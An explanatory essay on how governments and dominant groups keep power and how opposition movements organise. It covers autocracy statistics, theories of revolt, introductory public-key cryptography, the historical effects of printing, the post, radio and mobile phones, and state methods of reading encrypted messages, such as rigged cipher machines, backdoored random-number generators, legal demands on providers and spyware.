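# How Governments and Dominant Groups Could Use AI and Codebreaking to Keep Power, and How Opposition Movements Could Respond

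## How rulers keep power and what encryption protects

Rulers want to know who is organising against them, and their opponents want to keep this secret. Artificial intelligence (AI) can sort more messages, camera footage and official records than any police force could review. It can also help specialists search for weaknesses in the encryption that protects private conversations, bank transfers and state secrets. A *dominant group* is any group that holds decisive power in a society, such as a government, ruling party, army, security service or large company. A *counter-movement* is an organised group that wants to change or replace the existing order.

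The terms "status quo" and "counter-movement" don't imply that either side is right. The status quo may be an elected government with independent courts, and the counter-movement may be an armed group that wants to abolish both. Democracies also keep secrets and watch people, and states of every kind have legitimate reasons to investigate murder, kidnapping, the sexual abuse of children and plans for political violence. Intercepting a message can save a hostage or expose a newspaper's source. Whether the power to intercept messages protects people or harms them depends largely on what the state treats as a crime and whether anyone can stop the investigator.

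*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in the world at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people, some 6 billion, live in the autocracies. The true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, because 21 countries lie very close to the dividing line. The figures come from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

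An "autocratising" country is becoming less democratic, whether it started as a democracy or an autocracy. Nord and colleagues count 44 such countries, with 41% of the world's population, up from 12 in 2005. Only 18 countries are becoming more democratic. Six of the ten newest cases of autocratisation identified by the V-Dem Institute are in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States is no longer classed as a liberal democracy, which combines fair elections with working checks on the executive, though its elections have so far held steady.

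Democracies and autocracies also share some techniques of control. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and similar work, one each from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both kinds of regime, though they had expected sharp differences. These features included administrative data that officials had pooled for law enforcement and human checks that users ignored. Six cases, chosen partly because public documents existed in English, cannot show how common this overlap is.

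### The two problems of an autocrat

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that every dictator faces two conflicts. The first is with the majority he excludes from power, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control. The second is with the people who rule alongside him, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

A ruler needs supporters because he cannot command the troops, run the ministries and find the money alone. Svolik uses the term *ruling coalition* for the people who support a dictator and, jointly with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he inherited a coalition that his father had assembled from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials.

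Such alliances are treacherous because no court can enforce bargains between the dictator and his allies, and either side can always resort to violence. The allies can deter him from taking more than his share only by threatening to remove him, so he has a strong reason to weaken them first. A dictator who wins several of these struggles, as Stalin did, becomes too powerful for his allies to remove. Ruling committees that meet regularly and follow fixed rules can reduce suspicion, because they let the allies see whether the leader is keeping his word. But Svolik finds that the rules constrain a leader only when his allies can still enforce them. They constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao in China, but not Mao.

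To find out which conflict is more dangerous for rulers, Svolik listed all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. It was clear how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup (removal by regime insiders) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
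| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

In these figures, "coup" means removal by any insider, with or without soldiers, so Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964 counts. The data leave out leaders who died naturally, lost an election, handed power to an heir or were voted out by a ruling body. The 68% is therefore a share of forced exits and does not measure how likely a given dictator is to fall.

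Since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' exits and revolts for a larger one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that military coups ended almost half of all autocrats' tenures in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10% in the final decade of the data. The share ended by revolts rose from 4% to 12%. (These percentages include peaceful exits, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) The decline in coups has since partly reversed, at least in Africa, where Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven between 2020 and 2025. Juntas are also at risk from their own soldiers. In August 2026, young troops in Niger mutinied against the military government, as ABC News reported in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling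 junta* (2026).

Any such tally also separates popular uprisings from defections by a ruler's allies, though the two can happen together, and crowds are most dangerous to a ruler when they split his coalition. Svolik's own example of a popular uprising is Romania in 1989, where a crowd of about 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceauşescu, but the army's refusal to keep using force ensured his fall. In Madagascar in October 2025, after weeks of protests led largely by young people, an elite army unit that had helped bring the president to power in 2009 sided with the protesters and he fled, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted*.

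Rulers respond to pressure from the population with concessions and force. In 2011 Asad's government raised public salaries and heating-oil subsidies, and within weeks of the first protests it was firing live rounds at demonstrators. Relying on force creates a threat inside the ruling coalition, because soldiers strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to turn on the regime. Once the ruler cannot survive without them, they can demand money and influence. Svolik argues that Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly equipped for this reason.

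Rulers can also use repression to placate their own elite. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) describes how Mexico's presidents opened up the economy against the wishes of their party's elite, then compensated that elite by cracking down on an opposition they had long tolerated. Kaire suspects that AI firms whose success depends on Xi Jinping could become a new base of support for him in China and give him more leeway with the established elite, but adds that nobody yet knows how far this goes.

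Elected leaders who erode democracy lose power in other ways. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 episodes of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six leaders lost elections, most recently Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and term limits stopped another six. Such leaders built consolidated authoritarian systems only in Nicaragua and Venezuela. Protests outside election season rarely removed a leader directly. Elections are therefore the opposition's best tool where they still affect who governs. However, these leaders held office for nine years on average, which gave them plenty of time to do damage.

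### Why discontent stays hidden

Most people who dislike their government never act against it, partly out of fear and partly because of a *collective action problem*. The economists Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock argued that everyone who wants change would gain from a successful revolt, even those who stayed at home, so each person does best by letting others take the risk. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) reviews fifty years of work on this paradox of revolution.

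The logic fits in one line. A self-interested person joins only if

*p × B + R > C*

where *B* is what a new order would be worth to her, *p* is the amount by which her own participation raises the chance of success, *R* is any private reward for taking part and *C* is the expected cost. Suppose she values the change at $100,000 and her presence improves the odds by one in a million. The first term is then ten cents, against a possible prison sentence. Tullock concluded, as Econlib, an online economics library, summarises the argument, that participants must expect some large benefit tied to their own participation, such as a job in the new government.

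Vast numbers of people have joined revolutions, which contradicts the bare version of this argument. Courtois and colleagues judge that none of the proposed solutions fully resolves the paradox. People also act out of anger, duty and loyalty to friends, which the inequality leaves out unless one counts them in *R*. The inequality is still a good guide to what a ruler can do easily. He can leave *B* alone and raise *C*, provided he can find out who took part.

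Fear of punishment also affects what people say. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) bases a theory of revolution on *preference falsification*, or hiding one's real political views in public to avoid the consequences of voicing them. In his model, people choose a public position based on the rewards and punishments others attach to it and the personal satisfaction of being honest. Their wish for a better government plays no part in the choice, because one voice hardly affects the outcome. If the penalties are heavy enough, a regime that most people privately hate can have wide public support.

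When people hide their opposition, everybody misjudges how secure the government is. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In May 1978 the empress was still asking who Khomeini was, and Khomeini himself told close associates that spring that the Shah would suppress the unrest. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) gives the same account of eastern Europe in 1989, where people had made their governments look invincible by hiding their antipathy. The penalty for dissent shrinks as more people dissent, so each person has some point at which speaking out becomes worthwhile, and a small shock can set off a large movement.

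This theory explains surprises better than it predicts them. People in a quiet country may be hiding their anger or may be fairly content, and a direct survey cannot tell which. Researchers have tried list experiments, in which each respondent in one group says how many of several harmless statements they agree with. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as support for the president. Nobody reveals which statements they chose, and the difference between the group averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive one. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023) reports estimates of support for Vladimir Putin that are 10 to 20 percentage points below his poll ratings, but placebo tests suggested that the method itself may have produced some of the gap.

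### What encryption does

Encryption turns a readable message, the *plaintext*, into text that looks random. A *key*, in practice a long number, controls the scrambling, and anyone with the right key can undo it. The scrambling procedure is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key. A common key length is 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. People who practise *codebreaking*, which means reading or forging protected data without the key, therefore look for mathematical shortcuts or mistakes in the software.

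If sender and recipient use the same key, they first have to share it, and for most of history that took a meeting or a trusted courier. *Public-key cryptography*, which researchers made public in the 1970s, lets strangers agree on a key over a line that anyone may be tapping. In a toy version, Anna and Ben openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Anna picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 17. Ben secretly picks 3, does the same with the 3rd power and sends back 10. Anna then raises Ben's 10 to the 7th power, Ben raises Anna's 17 to the 3rd, and each divides by 23 and takes the remainder. Both get 14, which they can use as their key even though neither of them sent it.

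An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10 can find the secret numbers by trial and error because the numbers are so small. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or they use *elliptic-curve cryptography*, a similar calculation with points on a curve that gives strong protection with shorter keys. The protection lasts as long as nobody has a fast way to work out the secret numbers from the public ones, and nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

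Digital signatures rely on related mathematics. The owner of a private key signs a message or software, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. Phones check the signature on an update before installing it. Someone who could calculate private keys from public ones could therefore impersonate people and institutions as well as read their messages.

Whether a messaging service can read its users' messages depends on who holds the decryption keys. Many services encrypt messages only on the way to the company's computers, where the company can read them and hand them over if a court or ministry orders it to. With *end-to-end encryption*, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the messages, so the company cannot read them. A state that has seized or infected a phone can still read what its owner reads.

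Encryption of this kind also leaves much of the *metadata* exposed, which records who contacted whom, when, from where and how often. If one phone contacts the same forty people on the evening before every march, an analyst can guess that its owner is the organiser without reading any messages.

### Who needs private communication

A private channel helps organisers overcome the obstacles that Tullock and Kuran described. People can discover that others share their views before any of them takes a public risk, and a ruler who cannot identify the planners has trouble punishing them. Interception has the opposite effect, even on people whom no one is watching. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, from October 2026, describes a "chilling effect" that spreads fear of reprisal from individual targets to whole communities. The report covers spyware, bulk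 interception, the extraction of data from phones and other tools in both democratic and authoritarian states.

Secrecy helps a small group more than a large one, though. A coup takes a handful of people, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note, while a revolt takes tens of thousands. A handful can meet privately in person. A chat group with five thousand members probably contains an informer, and encryption can't stop an informer from passing messages on. Mass movements also need to be seen, because visible numbers persuade others to join. Encryption protects their planners and their contacts with journalists and lawyers better than it protects the crowd.

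The state has at least as much to hide as the dissidents do. Its diplomats and generals, along with banks and power companies, rely on much the same mathematics to protect their data. A *backdoor* is a deliberate weakness or extra key that lets a third party read protected data, and any foreign intelligence service that finds one can use it. Encryption also affects power within the ruling coalition. A ruler who can read his generals' messages may learn of a coup in time to stop it. But he needs someone to do the reading, and a security chief who can read everyone's messages, including the ruler's, gains the kind of leverage that made Ben Ali wary of a strong army.

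## What earlier communication technologies did for rulers and for movements

The history of printing, the post, radio and mobile phones fits one common account of how new media affect politics less well than its popularity suggests. In that account, a new medium first helps people who are out of power, because rulers have not yet learned to control it, and then helps the rulers once they have.

The claim is hard to test because places that adopt a technology early are often larger, richer and better educated than places that adopt it late, and any of these differences could also make people more rebellious. Economists therefore look for an *instrument*, an accident that affected who got the technology but had no other influence on politics. If the places the accident favoured also saw more revolt, the technology probably contributed. The weak point of this method is always the assumption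 that the accident had no other influence.

### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg started printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and for two generations printing mostly served the institutions already in charge. The Catholic Church was one of the biggest early customers. It ordered papal decrees, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which promised relief from punishment for sins. Half of all books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, liturgical books and devotional tracts, according to the history *Print and the Reformation*. Many early printers went bankrupt, and those who survived depended more and more on orders from church and state.

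Martin Luther began his attack on Church abuses in 1517, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies. The reformers' pamphlets were about eight pages long, so they were cheap and easy to hide, and people read them aloud to neighbours who could not read. Because paper was heavy and costly to transport, texts spread mainly by reprinting, and people in or near a city with a press had much better access to them.

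Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to turn Protestant. A raw comparison suggests they were less likely to. But printers settled in big cities and bishops' seats, where the Church was also strong, so Rubin used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether it had a press. Gutenberg's associates kept the alloys for casting type secret, and printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles. Luther's movement began 250 miles away in Wittenberg, so being close to Mainz should not in itself have made a city Protestant. By this estimate, having a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600.

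These figures depend heavily on the instrument. When Rubin controlled for city size, bishops, universities and geography without using it, he found no clear effect in 1530 and differences of only 9.4 and 11.0 points in 1560 and 1600. He thinks this simpler method understates the effect because it misses some of the Church's influence. That is plausible, but a different statistical model using the same instrument gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was slightly negative, though indistinguishable from zero. The published version, Rubin (2014), puts the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) also concludes that the press helped Protestantism spread, but Rubin co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation. The evidence that presses helped is stronger than the evidence that they helped by 52 points.

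Printers also had to be willing to print Luther, and this depended partly on their competitors. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, found that the number of rival firms in a city affected what printers published. City councils, which were initially hostile to the reformers, were good customers, usually of one favoured printer. If that printer was the only one in town, he could lose his contracts by printing Protestant works. A rival had less to lose and needed something different to sell. In Basel, where printers had concentrated on scholarly Latin, Adam Petri cornered the local market in evangelical books. Conviction often mattered little, and some printers published both Luther and the pope's denunciation of him in the same year.

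To separate the effect of competition from that of local demand, the two economists used the deaths of master printers, which tended to break up local cartels and let newcomers in. An early draft of the study, *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), covers 191 German-speaking cities and classifies religious works as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their long titles. One extra firm before the Reformation led to about 134 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554, with a wide margin of error (roughly 15 to 250). Catholic output also rose, by about 56 publications, and the results do not consistently rule out that competition helped both sides equally.

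Competition among printers also lowered book prices, which fell by 25% when one more printer entered a city, according to Dittmar and Seabold's summary for the London School of Economics. In *Media, markets and institutional change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) report that competition had the greatest effect on Protestant printing in cities with the least autonomy from feudal lords. Competition therefore partly made up for these cities' lack of political freedom.

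Catholic authorities responded with both print and force. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that religious printing in local languages increased in Catholic cities too, although Protestants stayed ahead, especially in the vernacular, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)*. The Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and the Counter-Reformation won back many Austrian cities. Some city councils and princes who resented the Church's power changed sides and brought in reforming preachers, and conversion usually allowed them to seize Church property. Protestantism had begun as a challenge to the established order, but Protestant governments joined Catholic ones in persecuting the Anabaptists, a more radical movement that also used the press.

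In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall doubt that historians can generalise from Germany in these years. Germany had many printers and many small governments, so a banned author could often find a press in the next jurisdiction. France had printers too, but the crown violently suppressed Protestants for decades.

### The Ottoman restrictions

The Ottoman sultans did not officially support printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until the 1720s. But they had allowed Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal to open a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians to open one in the 1560s, as long as each group printed only in its own alphabet. The empire also adopted firearms quickly, so a general dislike of foreign inventions cannot explain the delay.

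Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the sultans were protecting their tax revenue. Religious scholars taught the population that the sultan had a right to rule and collect taxes. They could do this because they controlled the transmission of knowledge, which was largely oral, and cheap books would have broken their monopoly. In the model, a ruler's revenue is

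*R = k × θ × e^(γθ)*

where *k* is a constant and *θ* is the extent to which society uses the technology, starting at 1 for no use at all. Output grows in proportion to *θ*. The term *γ* is positive if the technology adds to the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it undermines it, in which case he collects a shrinking share of the growing output. Suppose that full use would triple output (*θ* = 3) and that *γ* is −0.5. Revenue is then 0.61*k* without the technology and 0.67*k* with full use, but 0.74*k* if the ruler stops people at *θ* = 2. He does best by allowing some uses and forbidding others. If *γ* is below −1, any use at all costs him money and he bans it.

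A ban on a script was also easier to enforce than a ban on individual titles, because anyone can see which alphabet a book is in, while checking titles takes many literate censors. According to this account, the sultans relaxed the ban when they had come to rely more on local notables and less on religious scholars for legitimacy.

The evidence is a model and a historical narrative, without a statistical test. Even the ban is partly an inference. Nobody has found the 1485 decree that historians often cite, which supposedly threatened printers with death, and the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. The better evidence for a ban is that the wording of the eighteenth-century permission implies the sultan was lifting a restriction, and that the only books printed in Arabic script before the eighteenth century came from abroad. Low demand could explain some of the delay, since perhaps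 2–3% of the population could read even around 1800. Coşgel and colleagues reply that printing would still have been profitable, and that literacy was low partly because books were scarce.

If they are right, the Ottomans are a serious exception to the popular account, because their rulers saw the danger early and kept print away from most of their subjects for over two centuries. Much of the harm fell on those subjects. The empire still had a much lower density of presses in 1700, and Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* links the delay to long-run losses in education.

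### Mazzini's letters

A government can also encourage people to use a medium while reading what they send through it. England's parliament created a single state post in 1657 partly, it said, to help uncover "dangerous and wicked designs" against the state. By the 1840s the London Post Office had a secret office that opened foreign mail, and a small Deciphering Branch broke diplomatic codes. Britain also introduced the penny post in 1840, which made letters cheap enough for far more people to send.

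Giuseppe Mazzini, an Italian exile in London, used the post to organise a movement for a united Italian republic. In 1844 he began to suspect someone was reading his mail. He and his friends put poppy seeds, hairs and grains of sand into envelopes, and the letters arrived without them. That June the radical MP Thomas Duncombe raised the matter in the House of Commons. The home secretary, Sir James Graham, had signed a warrant in March to have the letters opened, after a request from Austria, which ruled much of northern Italy. The British government had then passed some of the information to the Austrians.

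In July the authorities in Naples executed the brothers Attilio and Emilio Bandiera, correspondents of Mazzini who had landed in Calabria to start an uprising. Mazzini's supporters blamed the British government. But one of the brothers' companions had betrayed them, so the letters may have made no difference.

Secret committees of both houses of Parliament investigated. The government closed the secret office and the Deciphering Branch the same year, and Britain did not have another permanent codebreaking organisation until 1914. Ministers kept the legal power to open letters under a warrant.

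The state had the advantage at first, but Mazzini gained by exposing the letter-opening. He became much better known in Britain and won sympathy there, though Italy united under a king in 1861, not as the republic he wanted. A single episode with no comparison cannot show how often exposure restrains a government. Mazzini's gain also depended on newspapers and an elected parliament that could embarrass ministers. Austria's letter-openers carried on until the revolution of 1848, and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, read mail for almost four decades.

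### Radio in Weimar and Nazi Germany

Radio is harder for outsiders to use, because a transmitter is expensive and easy to find. German radio began in 1923 and was deliberately apolitical for most of the 1920s. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first parliamentary democracy, started to broadcast pro-government political news, and it kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. He had never had access to radio before, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

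Because the message changed twice while most of the transmitters stayed in place, researchers can compare the effects of different messages in the same places. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated signal strength for 958 districts from the location and power of transmitters and the surrounding terrain, then tracked the Nazi vote through five parliamentary elections. Between 1930 and 1932, better reception reduced the Nazi vote. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933 radio had the opposite effect, and they estimate that without it the party would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%.

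Broadcasters built transmitters near large populations, so places with better reception tended to have more city voters, who differed from rural ones in many ways. To account for this, Adena and colleagues track the same districts over time and check that reception had no effect on votes before the broadcasts became political. These checks make the direction of the effect fairly convincing. The national totals are less certain, because they use the effect of a somewhat stronger signal to estimate what would have happened with no radio at all. In the 1933 campaign the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings, and no statistical model can fully separate the effects of this repression from those of the broadcasts.

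After the Nazis had consolidated their power, radio reception increased the number of antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after other Germans had denounced them. In places with little history of antisemitism, it reduced both. The researchers measured that history partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. The broadcasts must have changed some people's minds, and put listeners off in some towns, because merely signalling that persecution would go unpunished should not have reduced persecution anywhere.

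Germany's democratic government helped build the radio system that Hitler used. In the second half of 1932 it merged the regional broadcasters under the interior ministry and required all of them to carry a daily government hour. The government probably saw this as a way to defend the state against extremists. When the Nazis took office a few months later, they inherited a centralised system that already had an audience.

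### Mobile phones and social networks

A mobile phone lets its owner send messages as well as receive them, and early enthusiasts called it a "liberation technology". Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, combined maps of phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of protests and surveys of who took part. They found that coverage increased protest only during economic downturns. Downturns give people more to complain about. They also lower *C*, the cost of protesting in the inequality from the previous section, because someone without work loses no wages by joining a march. Manacorda and Tesei present the finding as support for a more modest version of the enthusiasts' argument.

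Phone companies build masts where they expect customers, so the two economists also used lightning as an instrument for coverage. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the expansion of coverage. In the working-paper version of *Liberation Technology*, the effects estimated this way were, if anything, larger. One of their main sources on protest, the GDELT Project, builds its database from news reports. Journalists can more easily hear about a march in a town with phone coverage, so some of the extra protests may only be extra reports. The surveys of individual participants do not have this problem, so reporting is less likely to explain the whole result.

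Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied the Russian protests that followed the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. They found that a 10% increase in the number of users of VK, Russia's largest social network, raised the probability of a protest in a city by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. To isolate VK's effect, they used differences in where its early users came from as an instrument. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 while at St Petersburg State University, and fellow students were among the first users and brought in friends from home. VK therefore spread earlier in cities that happened to send students there in Durov's years than in cities that had sent them a few years earlier or later.

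VK seems to have helped people who were already unhappy with the government find each other and agree on a time and place to protest, rather than turning people against the government. Two findings suggest this. Before the protests began, users in cities with more VK were more supportive of the government, and there were fewer protests where users were split between VK and Facebook. The study covers only one wave of protest in one country, though, and raising turnout does not necessarily change who governs. Putin won the presidency again in March 2012. By 2014 Durov had lost control of VK to owners friendly to the Kremlin, which gave the state influence over the network its opponents had used.

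*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) studied opinion rather than protest, matching the spread of 3G, the first widely used mobile broadband, to surveys of more than 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G arrived in a region. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not benefit.

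Mobile broadband reduced approval of the government in surveys only where the state did not censor the internet. This may be because censorship works, but the difference may also partly reflect that people in heavily censored countries have more reason to hide their opinions from interviewers. Regions also change in other ways as their networks improve, and comparisons over time cannot fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of broadband.

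### Do challengers really gain first?

VK fits the popular account well. Printing fits it only if the story begins with Luther in 1517 and leaves out the earlier decades when the Church was a major customer of printers. State officials had the early advantage with the post, as the Weimar government did with political radio. The account may appeal to people partly because they remember the pamphlets of movements that won better than the leaflets of those that lost.

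How many people can publish without the ruler's permission seems to matter more than how old the medium is. Sixteenth-century Germany had competing printers under many governments, while German radio in 1933 had a single controller, and the politics of its broadcasts changed within days of a new chancellor taking office. VK was also a single company, but its founder still ran it in 2011. This explanation rests on a handful of cases that researchers chose because they were dramatic, so it is only a reasonable guess.

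The effect of a medium also depends on existing grievances and prejudices. African phone users protested more when the economy was shrinking, and Nazi broadcasts worked best on listeners who were already hostile to Jews. Movements can manage without a new medium, as in Leipzig in 1989, when crowds gathered without mobile phones or the internet.

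## Six ways a state can read encrypted messages

The method Anna and Ben used earlier to agree on a key in public is named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published it in 1976. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered the principle a few years before and kept it secret until 1997. Suppose Anna and Ben use the method again with the same public numbers, 5 and 23, but Anna's secret number is now 6 and Ben's is 15. Anna sends 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. Ben sends 19, and both arrive at the key 2.

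An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19, but not the secrets, 6 and 15, or the key, 2. The key is the remainder when 5⁹⁰ is divided by 23, and the exponent 90 comes from multiplying the secrets. Multiplying 8 by 19 adds the secrets instead, which gives 5²¹ and a remainder of 14. To find the key, she has to work backwards from 8 to 6, which mathematicians call the *discrete logarithm problem*. Here that takes only six tries, because the powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and then 8. If Anna and Ben replace 23 with a well-chosen number of 600 digits or more, no publicly known method finds the answer in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

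A state can try to solve this problem now, or record the traffic and hope to solve it later. It can also avoid the problem by weakening the system in advance, forcing the provider to help, breaking into a phone, or secretly taking over the messaging service.

### Building in a weakness

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. They had the company rig many of the machines so that their codebreakers could read the messages. More than 120 countries bought from the firm. The United States read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979 and passed Argentine ones to Britain during the Falklands War. According to an internal CIA history, Crypto AG's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded in the 1980s.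 The CIA kept the operation going until 2018, and journalists exposed it in 2020.

The Soviet Union and China never trusted the company enough to buy from it, so the United States could not use the scheme to read the messages of the two governments that interested it most. The scheme worked best against countries that could not design their own machines.

A state can weaken modern software by tampering with its random numbers. A key starts as a random number, so anyone who can predict that number can work out the key. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NSA staff had promoted. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. A year later Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict the generator's future output from a small sample. Documents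 that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The NSA's budget for making commercial systems exploitable had reached a quarter of a billion dollars a year by 2013, according to the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein in Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

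The network-equipment maker Juniper used the same generator in its firewalls. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had altered its code. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced one of the generator's points with their own, which let them decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private.

### Compelling the provider

A government can also demand access openly. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government kept a spare key to every chip. Two agencies would each hold half of each key and release it only for an authorised wiretap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the access mechanism and still use the encryption. Few people outside government bought the phones, and the plan had failed by 1996.

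Britain has had more success with Apple. The company's Advanced Data Protection feature stores the keys to a user's iCloud account only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot open the account even for a court. The government secretly gave Apple a "technical capability notice", an order to keep the ability to help investigators. Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) recounts that Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025. The following month, Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two other claimants filed a complaint, and Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes it.

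For almost two years ministers refused to say whether the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that it did (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges found that adversaries would gain no information from the confirmation that they could not get elsewhere. They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), so the order has worked, but apparently only in Britain.

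In the European Union, governments and the European Parliament are arguing about whether providers should scan messages for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal, which opponents call "Chat Control", included scanning encrypted content. Temporary rules now let providers scan voluntarily but exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan under these rules.

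Negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep encrypted content out of the permanent law too. Then Ireland, which chaired the talks for the member states, proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit *client-side scanning*, in which software on the phone checks messages before they are encrypted (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

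The talks ended without a deal on 8 December 2026 (Lekander, 2026, *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who has campaigned against the law for years, writes in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* (2026) that governments wanted to make the scanning of unsuspected users' messages permanent, while the Parliament wanted to limit scanning to suspects. The temporary rules run until 3 April 2028. The Commission's broader plan for lawful access to data, published in 2025, includes better decryption tools for the EU police agency Europol from 2030.

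China's counter-terrorism law goes further and requires telecom and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But a provider can only hand over what it can read, so a state that relies on this method also has to block or ban services that hold no keys.

### Breaking into the device

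Spyware on Anna's phone can copy Ben's message once the phone has decrypted it, however strong the encryption is. The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can infect some phones without the owner touching anything. It can then read messages and photos, track the phone's location and switch on the microphone.

NSO says it sells Pegasus for fighting terrorism and serious crime. In 2024, Polish prosecutors found that the authorities had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages from his phone, and the governing party won. Nobody can say whether the hacking affected the result, but it gave the governing party access to the opposition's plans.

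Privacy International's chapter on spyware also covers Greece, Serbia, Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico, the Gulf states and the US immigration enforcement agency. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that most EU countries have at least one surveillance-technology company. EU governments have continued to allow exports to countries where the technology has probably contributed to abuses.

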